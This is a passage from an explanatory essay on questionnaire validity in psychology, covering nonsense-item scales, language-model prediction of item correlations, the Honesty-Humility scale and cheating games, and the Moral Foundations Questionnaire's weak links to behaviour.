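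The gavagai items had a Cronbach's alpha of .91. Two factors, correlated at .42, accounted for 99 percent of the items' common variance. The total scores correlated at .41 with scores on Dweck's original scale. They also correlated with agreeableness and openness, but only at .09. In the other two studies alpha was .96, and a single factor accounted for 92 percent of the common variance in the Latin items and 98 percent in the blank ones, which are better results than many published questionnaires produce.

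Maul concluded that researchers should expect such results from survey data by default and should not treat them as evidence of validity. He claimed that bad questionnaires can pass the checks, not that they always do.

Alpha and factor analysis use only the correlations among the items, and people can produce high correlations without having any view on the subject. Suppose three quarters of the participants answer the first of eight items at random and repeat that answer for the rest, while the other participants answer every item at random. Any two items will then correlate at .75, which gives an alpha of .96 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the one-factor model will fit the correlations perfectly. A researcher could find out that nobody had understood the items only by asking the participants. According to Wolf, in *Validity and Validation*, researchers rarely present evidence that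 people understand survey items as intended.

### What the participants were doing

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017) replied to Maul in *How to Measure Nothing* that the gavagai scale might measure something. If each participant replaced "gavagai" with a quality they chose themselves, their answers would reflect a real belief about whether people can change that quality. The answers would be consistent because the eight items are practically the same question. The psychologist Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a narrow topic that looks like a broad trait because the researcher has asked about it many times.

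Arias et al. tested this by giving the gavagai items to 610 people and asking afterwards whether they had given the word a meaning. About 81 percent had. Among the 77 people who took it to mean intelligence, alpha was .97 and scores correlated at .94 with scores on the original scale, which to them was the same questionnaire. Among those who took it to mean personality, alpha was also .97, but the correlation was .65. Among the 114 people who gave the word no meaning, alpha was only .55 and the correlation .21.

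This explains Maul's first study much better than the other two, in which participants had hardly anything to interpret. Arias et al. therefore asked another 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was .89, and the one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, better than it fitted seven real adjectives for extraversion. But a model that sorted people into three unordered classes fitted the invented adjectives even better. About half of the participants scattered their answers, two fifths mostly chose "very inaccurate", and the rest stayed near the midpoint. For the real adjectives, the single continuous factor fitted better than the classes.

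The same people also answered seven meaningful but largely unrelated items, which produced no factor. Rhemtulla and colleagues had expected this result, which counts against Maul's claim that good results are the default. A questionnaire can fail the checks if its items give people clear reasons to answer them differently. It passes most easily when the items give no such reasons, either because they all mean nearly the same thing or because they mean nothing.

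Rhemtulla and colleagues also point out that the usual methods assume the researcher has written items about the right attribute, and were never designed to detect when that assumption is wrong. This is a fair defence of the methods, but psychologists who rely on them have little evidence that their items measure honesty or any other particular attribute.

### Findings that follow from the meanings of words

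Maul's participants had to supply the meaning of the items themselves. Ordinary items already have meanings, which may largely determine how the answers correlate. The Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund argued from the late 1970s that many psychological findings follow from the meanings of words, so no data could have refuted them. For example, people are surprised when something happens that they did not expect. A researcher could test this experimentally and report a significant effect, but if the participants were not surprised, the researcher would conclude that they had expected the event or misunderstood the question. Smedslund called such research pseudo-empirical.

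Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, applied a similar idea to questionnaires. Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same. Similarly, though less strictly, someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job". If most correlations among items arise this way, a computer should be able to predict them from the text before anyone answers.

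That requires a number for how similar two items are in meaning. Arnulf and colleagues got one from latent semantic analysis, which has four steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each of a large number of texts, and give less weight to common words. Arnulf and colleagues used about 460,000 newspaper articles, business articles and press releases.
2. Compress the table of counts with singular value decomposition, a relative of factor analysis. Each word is now a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions. Words from similar contexts lie close together, even if they never occur in the same text.
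3. Combine the vectors of the words in an item into one vector for the item.
4. Take the cosine of the angle between the vectors **a** and **b** of two items, which is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). It is near 1 if the items have similar meanings and near 0 if they are unrelated.

With this method, "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" have a similarity of .80, although they share no words. Arnulf and colleagues also used a second algorithm, which uses a lexical database to measure how closely the words of two items are related. They then used the similarities to predict the correlations in four surveys of Norwegians. The table gives the percentage of variance explained by wording alone, and then by wording together with the scale each item belonged to.

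| Instruments | Respondents | Wording alone | Wording and scale membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire | 1,649 employees of a financial company | 79 | 86 |
| The same, with scales for motivation and work outcomes | 255 employees of a research agency | 53 | 68 |
| Several leadership scales, with commitment, job satisfaction and work outcomes | 981 members of the armed forces | 47 | 87 |
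| NEO-FFI, a Big Five questionnaire | 5,332 business students | 0.4 | not reported |

These percentages refer to differences among correlations and do not mean that the algorithm could identify which employees admired their managers. The figure of 79 percent also depends partly on leadership theory. Neither algorithm can distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so Arnulf and colleagues used theory to decide in advance which leadership items should correlate negatively. They correctly identified 255 of the 264 negative correlations. The model with scale membership reproduced the average correlations between scales exactly, but any regression with a separate constant for each pair of scales would do that, whatever the wording.

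Even so, the results for wording alone are remarkable, especially because the newspapers were American and the respondents answered in Norwegian. In *Respondent Robotics*, an algorithm with access to semantic information replaced up to 86 percent of the real survey answers, and the alphas and factor structure stayed much the same. The replacement did not work without the semantic information.

The Big Five questionnaire was the exception. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this because personality tests are designed to cover a wide range of behaviour instead of rephrasing one statement. With newer language models, the exception looks less certain.

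### Predictions from newer language models

These models turn a whole sentence into a vector, called an embedding, that reflects how the words combine. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, adapted such a model in two stages. They first trained it on about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled, so that contradictory sentences would have vectors far apart. They then trained it on correlations from real surveys. In their pilot study, the model's predictions correlated at .71 with the observed correlations between items not used in training, at .86 with the reliabilities of scales, and at .89 with the correlations between scales.

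A preregistered test on new items gave lower figures, .59 for pairs of items and .84 for pairs of scales, after adjustment for sampling error. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, review this work and add their own test, which applied a general-purpose embedding model to 50 Big Five items answered by 874,434 people. The model's similarity scores for pairs of items correlated at .46 with the correlations between people's answers, accounting for about 21 percent of the variance. Arnulf and colleagues used a different questionnaire, but this result suggests that their 0.4 percent reflected the limits of the older algorithms as well as the way personality tests are written.

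Yanitski and Westbury's model still handled opposites poorly. It rated statements from opposite ends of the same trait about as similar as statements about two different traits.

People can also predict these correlations. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that every model they tested did better than the great majority of individual laypeople and academic experts. However, the experts' median predictions and a specialised network called PersonalityMap both outperformed the general language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

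Correlations can be predictable without being high. In a study that The Jerusalem Post covered in August 2026, researchers had ChatGPT write a personality questionnaire based on astrology. ChatGPT predicted the correlations among the items well, although the scales had weak internal consistency.

### How a restatement can look like a cause

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether moral concern makes people honest. Her scale of moral concern includes the item "It is important to me not to mislead people", and her scale of honest conduct includes "I take care not to give people a false impression". Few people would strongly agree with one and strongly disagree with the other, since they would seem confused or be admitting to dishonesty. If the two items correlate at .60, she can report that moral concern explains 36 percent of the variance in honest conduct. She may then recommend that schools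 cultivate moral concern, without having observed any honest conduct or changed anyone's moral concern.

More elaborate studies may still have this problem. Measuring concern in January and conduct in June would make the result look more causal, but the two questionnaire items would still mean nearly the same thing. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires (2026)* notes that similar wording may contribute even to the correlations between scales that psychologists use to judge validity.

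Adding a third variable can make the result more persuasive. In the second survey by Arnulf and colleagues, inspiring ("transformational") leadership correlated at .17 with work effort and at .32 with intrinsic motivation, which in turn correlated at .42 with effort. In a regression that includes motivation, the weight of leadership on effort falls from .17 to (.17 − .32 × .42) / (1 − .32²), or about .04. Psychologists usually call this mediation and take it to mean that leaders increase effort by motivating people. But the similarities among the texts followed the same pattern, so the result could arise because "motivation" is closer in meaning to both "leadership" and "effort" than those two are to each other. In the same way, overlap in meaning could make it look as if moral upbringing increases honesty by strengthening moral concern.

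### Replies to the semantic account

The semantic account explains why answers correlate, but not why one person scores higher than another. Arnulf and colleagues accept that nobody can predict from the text how someone will rate the first item. A woman's first answer on an eight-item honesty questionnaire may depend on how honest she is, and the rest may follow because the items mean much the same thing. Her score would then contain information about her honesty even if wording accounted for every correlation in the questionnaire. But those correlations would not be evidence that one attribute causes many kinds of honest conduct, because all eight answers might come only from her opinion of herself.

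Response habits and shared meanings also do not readily explain why scores predict conduct that researchers measure without a questionnaire. In the game-show study, people who rated themselves as more agreeable tended to give stronger shocks, and the voltage they gave was not an answer to a similarly worded item. By contrast, the correlations that Arias et al. list for Maul's gavagai scale are all with other questionnaire scores. Predicting conduct still would not show that the scores measure the attribute they are named after. For instance, someone who ticks boxes carelessly may also work carelessly, so a careless response style could predict poor performance.

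Words may also resemble one another because the behaviours they describe go together. People probably write "honest" and "reliable" in the same articles partly because they have met people who are both, so an algorithm that learns meanings from newspapers also learns something about people. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes? (2025)* concludes that language models capture parts of the underlying structure of human belief systems, which would be impossible if they had learned only definitions. This matters especially for Hommel and Arslan's model, which they trained on real people's answers. It may have learned which habits tend to occur together, even where neither follows from the other. Its accuracy shows that the new correlations were predictable, which is much weaker than Smedslund's claim that no data could have refuted them.

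Cases where wording and answers diverge are more informative. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in the answers but not in the wording, probably because the same people suffer from both. In another study they describe, similarities in wording among the items of a character-strengths inventory correlated at .67 with the correlations in the answers of 31,697 people. More than half of the variance remains unexplained, and could reflect character, the limits of the algorithm, and sampling error, among other things.

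### A reliable scale that points the wrong way

A questionnaire can detect a real difference among people and still mislead us about the attribute it is named after. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, studied how well people can tell when they are right or wrong. He wrote 64 items about this, gave them to 300 people, and kept the eight that worked best, such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments". The final scale had an alpha of .82, and a two-factor model fitted the answers acceptably.

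Another 179 people completed the scale about four weeks after doing two tasks. In one, they saw two boxes of dots for 300 milliseconds and judged which contained more. In the other, they completed patterns of abstract shapes. After each judgement about the dots, they rated their confidence from "guessing" to "certain", and 87 of them did the same for the patterns. The simplest measure of monitoring is a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong. Someone who is always certain scores zero, however many answers are correct. Double also used statistics designed to separate monitoring from skill at the task and from general confidence.

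The questionnaire scores correlated negatively with many of these measures, so people who reported better monitoring tended to be worse at it. They were also more confident in general and performed worse on the tasks, so the scale may have reliably measured how highly people thought of themselves. The negative result may not hold for every scale of this kind. An earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies on the broader topic of metacognition (people's awareness and control of their own thinking) found a small positive correlation of .22 between questionnaires and measures taken while people worked on a task, such as thinking aloud. Also, half of Double's items, such as "I always assess my performance", are about how often people monitor themselves, and someone could do that constantly without doing it well.

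The other half are about accuracy, and answering them correctly requires the ability the scale is supposed to measure. Honesty questionnaires have a similar problem, since a dishonest person may claim to be honest.

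## The Honesty-Humility scale and cheating for money

The Honesty-Humility scale predicts fairly well who will lie for money. Researchers have tested it on thousands of adults, using games in which the experimenter usually can't tell whether a particular player lied. This is about the strongest evidence personality psychology has that it can predict moral conduct, but it is much less clear what the evidence shows about causes.

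### Where the scale comes from

Honesty-Humility is one of the six traits in the HEXACO model of personality, which the psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed in the early 2000s as an alternative to the Big Five. Both models come from lexical studies, which assume that people have coined words for the differences in personality that matter to them. Researchers collect personality adjectives from a dictionary, ask people to rate themselves on each one, and factor-analyse the ratings. In English this mostly produced five factors, but Ashton and Lee noticed that studies in several other languages, including Dutch, French, Italian, Hungarian and Korean, supported six. The extra factor had words like "honest" and "sincere" at one end and words like "sly" and "greedy" at the other.

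Ashton and Lee define the trait as a tendency to be fair and genuine with other people even when one could exploit them and get away with it. The common short version of the questionnaire has ten items for it, spread over four facets:

- Sincerity is being genuine in personal relations. One item is about refusing to flatter a boss to get a raise.
- Fairness is avoiding fraud and corruption. Its items include "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large" and one about stealing a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught.
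- Greed Avoidance is a lack of interest in wealth, luxury and status. People lose points if they would greatly enjoy owning expensive things.
- Modesty is being unassuming and not expecting special treatment.

The scale therefore covers more than honesty. Someone who never lies but loves sports cars and thinks highly of himself could get a middling score.

### How cheating games work

In a typical game, a participant rolls a die in private and gets five euros for reporting a particular number, say a four. Some people really do roll a four, so participants can lie without fear of exposure. But the researcher can estimate how many people lied by comparing the share who reported a four with the one in six expected from a fair die.

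Suppose 600 people play and 40 percent of them, or 240, report a win. About 100 should have won honestly, which leaves 500 losers. The other 140 reported wins must have come from those losers, so 140 / 500, or 28 percent, of them lied. In general, if p is the probability of an honest win, the estimated share of would-be losers who lie is

d = (share reporting a win − p) / (1 − p)

which here is (.40 − .167) / .833 = .28. The formula assumes that nobody who wins reports a loss. If winners and losers are equally willing to lie, d is also the share of all players who were prepared to lie, including some who happened to roll a four and didn't need to.

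A reported win is a poor sign that any one player lied. Of the 240 people who reported a win, 100 had won by luck and were telling the truth. A researcher who simply correlates reported wins with honesty scores will therefore underestimate how closely the scores are related to lying.

Researchers can correct for this by including luck in the model. If d is the probability that a player is prepared to lie and p is the chance of winning, her probability of reporting a win is d + (1 − d)p, since she either is prepared to lie or is honest and gets lucky. The researcher then lets d, rather than the reported win, depend on the questionnaire score. Suppose 38 percent of low scorers and 15 percent of high scorers are prepared to lie in a game with a one-in-four chance of winning. About 54 percent of the low scorers and 36 percent of the high scorers will report a win, so the difference in reports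 is smaller than the difference in dishonesty.

### How well the scale predicts lying

Those two percentages for dishonesty are real estimates from *Who lies?* (2018), in which Heck, Thielmann and colleagues combined the raw data of 16 studies, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. Most participants were ordinary adults rather than students, and most were playing for five euros. Overall, an estimated 26 percent were prepared to lie. The estimate was 38 percent among people one standard deviation below the average in Honesty-Humility and 15 percent among people one standard deviation above it.

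The odds ratio was 0.53 (95 percent credible interval 0.47 to 0.60), so the odds of being prepared to lie roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in score. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Reinhardt, Trnka and Reinhard (2022) treated this result as equivalent to a correlation of .30 when planning the study reported in *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*. Mischel said that correlations between questionnaires and conduct rarely exceed that level. A correlation of .30 is good for predicting a single act, but even most low scorers were not prepared to lie.

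Heck and colleagues also checked some simpler explanations for the association, such as people cheating less because they had just described themselves as honest and wanted to be consistent. In half of the studies, at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the game, and the association was no weaker in those studies. It also hardly changed when the model included age and sex. Big Five Agreeableness, which was associated with stronger shocks in the French game show, was associated with slightly less cheating here, but it didn't help predict cheating once the model included Honesty-Humility.

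In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) gave 1,916 people two paid cheating tasks about five weeks apart. Several measures of Agreeableness predicted cheating, but again none improved on the prediction from Honesty-Humility alone. Neither self-control nor lie scales predicted cheating. Lie scales, like the questionnaire that Hartshorne and May gave to schoolchildren, treat claims to too many virtues as a sign of lying.

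The results for generosity and cooperation are weaker. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 770 studies of economic games, in which people divide money, trust a partner with it or pay into a common fund. It covered 51 broad and narrow traits, and none had an average correlation with prosocial behaviour above .26. The correlations tended to be strongest in games that offered a chance to exploit somebody, and Honesty-Humility is meant to measure reluctance to do that.

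### Bribes and misplaced generosity

The findings are less clear when a dishonest act involves another person. In *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* (2022), Tanner, Linder and Sohn had 225 business students fill in the Honesty-Humility scale and play a bribery game three weeks later. A "private citizen" and a "public official" each started with 35 units of game money, and the citizen could offer the official a bribe in return for a service worth 16. Offering cost the citizen 1 unit and accepting cost the official 5. If the official accepted a bribe of 6, the citizen would finish with 44 and the official with 36. Each successful bribe took money from students in a third role, who could do nothing about it. Of the 76 citizens, 60 offered a bribe, and 63 of the 76 officials were willing to accept one.

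Tanner and colleagues conclude that the scale predicts offering bribes better than accepting them, perhaps because people high in the trait avoid starting something corrupt. Their figures don't really support this. In the main analysis the coefficient was −0.30 for offering and −0.26 for accepting, with standard errors of 0.16 and 0.25. Only the coefficient for offering passed a lenient test of significance, but the difference between the two is much smaller than either standard error. The simple correlation was in fact stronger for accepting (−.19) than for offering (−.12). The data do suggest that higher scorers were somewhat less likely to take part in bribery in either role, though Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that groups of 76 are too small to detect such weak relations reliably.

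In *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, Ścigała, Schild and Zettler (2020) designed a game that puts two parts of the trait in conflict. A stranger starts with £10 and can pass some of it to the participant, who receives triple the amount. If the stranger passes everything, the participant has £30 to divide, and rolls a die in private and reports the result to decide the split. Reporting a one gives the stranger all the money, and each higher number moves £6 to the participant, so a four gives the participant £18 and the stranger £12. A six gives the participant all £30, so a participant who rolls a six must either lie or leave a trusting person with nothing.

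Across three studies with 7,080 people, those with higher scores reported lower numbers. Greater honesty could explain this, but not why only about 7 percent of the top tenth of scorers in the first study reported a six, when honest reporting would have given 17 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, an estimated 57 percent of those in this group who rolled a six reported another number, though the interval runs from 22 to 86 percent. There was no clear sign of such underreporting when the stranger had passed only £1. The estimate was 6 percent in the second study, where it could easily have been zero, and 28 percent in the third.

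This evidence is shaky because Ścigała and colleagues chose the top tenth after looking at the data, describe most of their analyses as exploratory, and did not find the pattern in the third study when they looked at the top quarter or the top half. Even if the pattern is real, it may not be about trust. In the third study the top scorers also reported too few twos and too many threes and fours. A two would have left them with £6 and the stranger with £24. They seem to have misreported to make the split more even, whether that lowered or raised their own share.

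The result would still affect how we interpret the ordinary dice game, where lying and taking money one isn't entitled to are the same act. We can't tell from that game whether high scorers are avoiding the lying or the taking. If some of them will lie to divide money evenly, then the scale partly predicts an aversion to unfair outcomes, and "honesty" is a slightly misleading name for what it predicts.

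### What an item about bribes can explain

"I would never accept a bribe" is close to a forecast of the respondent's own conduct. If people who agree with it take fewer bribes, that shows they know themselves reasonably well and answered candidly. We learn little about why they refuse, just as we would not explain an election result by finding that people who planned to vote for the winner did so.

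The problem is worse when the outcome is also measured by questionnaire. Reinhardt and colleagues asked 311 German students which of 39 kinds of academic cheating they had engaged in, such as copying in an exam or inventing a medical excuse, and found a clear negative association between cheating and Honesty-Humility. Similar wording in the two questionnaires could contribute to this association, and so could students' wish to look honest. Cheating games avoid both difficulties because the outcome is an act that costs or earns money. Heck and colleagues nevertheless concede that the trait they use as an explanation is very close to the behaviour they are explaining.

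Mõttus sees this closeness as one of two obstacles to a causal reading. A good explanation needs a trait that is conceptually distinct from the outcome, and evidence that the association belongs to the trait as a whole and not to a few items that happen to be on the questionnaire. His best example is a study in which impulsiveness predicted body weight, but two items about overeating accounted for the entire association. Without those items, impulsiveness would probably not have predicted weight at all, so it would be odd to say that impulsiveness makes people heavy.

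Mõttus's test follows from the reflective model. If a trait causes both the answers and the outcome, each item should correlate with the outcome in proportion to how strongly it reflects the trait. Suppose conscientiousness correlates at .25 with income and an item has a loading of .50 on conscientiousness. The item should then correlate at about .125 with income. If the correlation is much stronger, the item is probably related to income through something other than conscientiousness. The researcher can also drop the suspect items, preferably replacing them with others, and check whether the association between trait and outcome remains. Mõttus considers passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim about the trait.

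Fairness seems the facet of Honesty-Humility most likely to predict lying, since its items are about theft, fraud and bribes. Heck and colleagues calculated how well each facet predicted lying, on its own and then in a model with the other three.

| Facet | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio with the other facets included |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Greed Avoidance | 0.67 | 0.84 |
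| Modesty | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The scale predicts cheating for money surprisingly well. Modesty, whose items don't mention cheating, predicted lying about as strongly as Fairness did, and no facet did better than the whole scale. So the association doesn't arise only because people who say they would steal go on to steal. Heck and colleagues point out that these estimates are rough because each facet has only two or three items. The result also may not extend to other kinds of cheating. Reinhardt and colleagues cite earlier research in which Fairness predicted academic cheating better than the other three facets did.

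A single common cause would produce the pattern in the last column, so the column does not show that each facet makes its own contribution to honesty. Suppose one trait correlates at .40 with conduct and each facet has a loading of .60 on the trait. Each facet then correlates at .24 with conduct and at .36 with the other facets, and in a regression with all four each gets a weight of .24 / (1 + 3 × .36), or about .12. Each facet adds to the prediction only because all four measure the trait imperfectly and combining them reduces the error.

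### Whether a sum of facets could be the cause

Psychologists who replied to Mõttus disagreed about how much his test could show. In *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, Asendorpf (2016) thinks broad traits are useful for prediction and nearly useless for explanation, whatever the test's result. He describes a 1959 study in which the best predictor of whether psychiatric patients would relapse was the thickness of their files. A thick file predicts well because it reflects many different problems, but a doctor can't tell from its thickness what to treat. A low Honesty-Humility score might likewise predict cheating but do little to explain it, if the score combines greed, vanity, cynicism about rules and other things that each lead some people to cheat.

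Baumert, Schmitt and Blum object that a real cause could fail the test. In their imaginary example, extraversion makes people sociable, which helps them find a partner, but also domineering, which drives partners away. Sociability and dominance would then be related to marriage in opposite directions even though extraversion caused both. Similarly, in the game with the trusting stranger, the same trait might make a player more reluctant both to lie about a six and to keep the £30. Mõttus answers that researchers should then define the trait independently of how it is supposed to produce its effects, which nobody has quite done for Honesty-Humility.

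The most useful reply here is by van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, who compared a composite to the number of people on a train. If the facets can substitute for one another, their sum can be a cause even though no single attribute lies behind them. With five euros at stake, one player might tell the truth because she doesn't care about the money, while another would like the money but thinks that claiming it would be fraud. Each has enough of one attribute to keep her honest, and a player with a moderate amount of both might be honest too.

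They propose testing this by giving the components equal weights in a total and checking whether any component still predicts the outcome once the total is known. Heck and colleagues did not run this test, but their results suggest that Honesty-Humility might pass, because the odds ratios in the last column of the table are similar and their credible intervals overlap. Fairness may therefore be related to lying in the dice game only as part of the total.

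But the common-cause account predicts much the same thing. The two accounts make different predictions only if someone changes one facet and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a course made people less greedy and changed nothing else about them. They should cheat less afterwards if the facets are interchangeable parts of a composite, but as much as before if greed is only a symptom of an underlying trait, as in the reflective model. The 16 studies provide no evidence on this because none was designed to change anyone's traits.

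### The dark factor

Some of the same researchers have proposed a different common cause. Psychologists have scales for many unpleasant traits, including narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). People who score high on one tend to score high on the rest. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler attributed this to a single dark factor they call D. They describe it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

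Hilbig and colleagues found that narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism all predicted cheating in their two paid tasks, but almost entirely through what the four have in common. D is that common core, so it can also account for who cheats. Heck and colleagues report a latent correlation of −.80 between D and Honesty-Humility, so the two share 64 percent of their variance. D's proponents regard it as distinct from Honesty-Humility, partly because D includes the justifying beliefs.

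Comparing how well the two fit the questionnaire answers, or how much of the cheating each predicts, would not establish which of them is a cause. A model can fit well even when no single attribute produced the answers, as with the 100 small influences.

One questionnaire may predict cheating better than another only because it is more reliable, so better prediction doesn't settle the question either. Suppose both measure exactly the same attribute, which correlates at .40 with cheating. The ten Honesty-Humility items had a reliability of .74 in Heck and colleagues' data, so their total would correlate at .40 × √.74, or .34, with cheating. A longer questionnaire with a reliability of .95 would reach .39. If the longer one measured D, then D would seem to predict cheating better than Honesty-Humility, although the questionnaires differed only in length.

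Perhaps neither is the cause. A man who believes that everyone else cheats may see nothing wrong with bribes, agree that people deserve whatever they fall for, and claim five euros he didn't win. His answers to both questionnaires would reflect that belief and predict what he does. Evidence that most people tell the truth might then stop him from cheating, even if an intervention aimed at his character failed.

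### What twins and repeated measurements could add

Comparing identical twins can remove some of the confounding. They have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, so if the twin with the lower Honesty-Humility score also cheats more, neither genes nor a shared upbringing can explain the difference. An experience that only one twin had, such as a bad debt or a dishonest employer, could still explain it.

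Researchers more often use twin data to estimate how heritable a score is, but this is of limited help because a heritable score need not reflect one attribute. Asendorpf cites a twin study of extraversion in which five of the six facets had mainly genetic influences of their own, separate from those they shared. The four facets of Honesty-Humility could likewise all be heritable for different reasons.

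Measuring people first and testing them later rules out one form of reverse causation that the game-show study could not. In a cheating study where the questionnaire comes weeks before the die roll, the roll can't have affected the answers, but earlier cheating could have. Someone who has falsified his expenses for years may admit on a questionnaire that he is open to a bribe, and later lie about a die roll out of the same habit, in which case his score would predict the lie without having caused it.

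In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues measured the dishonesty of 1,916 people three times over a period of up to three years, in similarly structured situations. This kind of study can test whether the same people keep cheating, which Hartshorne and May doubted except where the situation stayed nearly the same. But consistent cheating would still need an explanation. To connect it to Honesty-Humility, researchers would also have to measure the trait repeatedly and test whether people cheat more after their own scores fall. Even then, an event such as losing a job might both lower a person's score and make five euros harder to resist. Tanner and colleagues recommend that future studies manipulate moral commitment instead of only measuring it. This would address the problem if researchers could do it without also changing what people want or what they think they can get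 away with.

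## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the direction of causation

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is about what respondents consider right and wrong, whereas most items on the Honesty-Humility scale are about what they would do or want for themselves. Psychologists have used the MFQ mainly to explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. The usual explanation is that people's moral intuitions lead them to their political views and also guide their conduct. MFQ scores are clearly related to political views but only weakly related to conduct, and researchers dispute whether the intuitions or the political views come first.

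### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory in the 2000s. They hold that people usually judge right and wrong by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. They trace these intuitions to five foundations, which supposedly evolved because they helped people survive in groups. Care concerns suffering and cruelty, fairness concerns cheating and unequal treatment, loyalty concerns betrayal of one's group, authority concerns disobedience, and sanctity concerns degradation and disgust. Culture and upbringing affect how strongly each foundation develops in a person. Haidt and Graham found that American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, the "individualising" foundations, while conservatives give more equal weight to these and the other three, the "binding" foundations.

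The questionnaire has two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, matter to them when they decide whether something is wrong. In the judgement part, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". Statements like this one are a poor basis for explaining politics because pride in the nation's history is already partly a political opinion, and one would expect it to correlate with conservatism.

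Even so, researchers often describe the foundations as causes. *A Moral Theory of Public Service Motivation*, for example, claims that differences in moral foundations "have effects on" political identity and donations.

Factor analysts disagree about how many attributes the questionnaire measures. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reports that some studies support five factors, others support only two (individualising and binding), and several studies outside Western countries could not reproduce the five. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* (Kosic, Theodorou and Leone, 2025) tested both models on the answers of 184 people in Italy. The five-factor model scored .72 and the two-factor model .69 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least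 .90. Kosic and colleagues used the two-factor model anyway because it was simpler.

In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2. It drops the relevance part and splits fairness into equality and proportionality, since someone may want rewards to match contributions without wanting everyone to have the same amount. A six-factor model fits responses to the MFQ-2 much better than the old model fitted responses to the original questionnaire. The better fit resolves one objection to the questionnaire, but it doesn't show that six attributes cause the responses.

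The main rival to the MFQ is the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire (MAC-Q), which Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues published in 2019. They think morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation, and they derive seven values from this: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fairness and property. Like the original MFQ, the MAC-Q has a relevance part and a judgement part.

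### Moral values and everyday behaviour

Van den Berg and colleagues tested how well such values predict what people do. They analysed three sets of data on Dutch respondents, two of them from a large panel whose members answer monthly surveys. The panel data included six MFQ items on care and fairness. For the third sample, which their students recruited, they used 12 MAC-Q items on group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness. The table gives the percentage of variance in behaviour that these values explained beyond what sex, age and education explained.

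| Behaviour | Respondents | Questionnaire | Extra variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of informal care given to others | 2,320 | MFQ | 0.1 |
| Hygiene during the 2020 coronavirus lockdown | 1,396 | MAC-Q | 1.8 |
| Not visiting vulnerable people during the lockdown | 1,396 | MAC-Q | 1.3 |
| Social distancing during the lockdown | 1,396 | MAC-Q | 2.7 |
| Days on which they ate chicken | 2,379 | MFQ | 0.0 |
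| Eating meat substitutes | 2,379 | MFQ | 0.5 |

The care and fairness items also did not predict who volunteered for humanitarian, environmental or religious organisations. Other researchers have had somewhat better results, but according to van den Berg and colleagues, even their significant correlations did not exceed .2 to .3, which corresponds to 4 to 9 percent of the variance.

Van den Berg and colleagues explain why the associations are so weak using a model by the psychologist James Rest. In this model, a person must notice that a value is at stake, judge which action it favours, decide to act on that judgement despite other wishes, and then do so. If each step succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the value would affect conduct in only 13 percent of cases. The same value can also favour opposite actions. Concern for others may lead one man to speed through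 town to get his mother to a hospital, and another man with the same score for care to keep to the limit so as not to hit anyone.

More specific values predicted behaviour better. The panel members had also rated statements about animals, such as "I feel a strong emotional bond with animals". Adding these ratings raised the explained variance in eating meat substitutes from 5.2 to 9.9 percent, and the coefficient for general care and fairness fell from .07 to .02. Van den Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that morality affects behaviour in ways that depend on the context. They may be right, but a question about animal welfare is also closer in content to a question about tofu, just as an item about bribes is closer to cheating than an item about modesty is.

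All behaviour in these studies was self-reported, so a wish to look good may have inflated even these weak associations, and careless answers may have reduced them. The measures were also rough. Van den Berg and colleagues did not include the MFQ items on loyalty, authority or sanctity, the four MAC-Q scales had low reliability (alphas of .49 to .61), and people who ate less chicken may have eaten more beef instead.

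Results from economic games are similar. Among 1,099 Turkish adults, the MFQ-2's six-factor model fitted almost perfectly, but the total score correlated at only .06 with how much people contributed to a common fund, in a game where a lottery decided whose choices would count. The MAC-Q correlated more strongly, at .22. So the MFQ-2's better factor structure did not make it a good predictor of cooperation.

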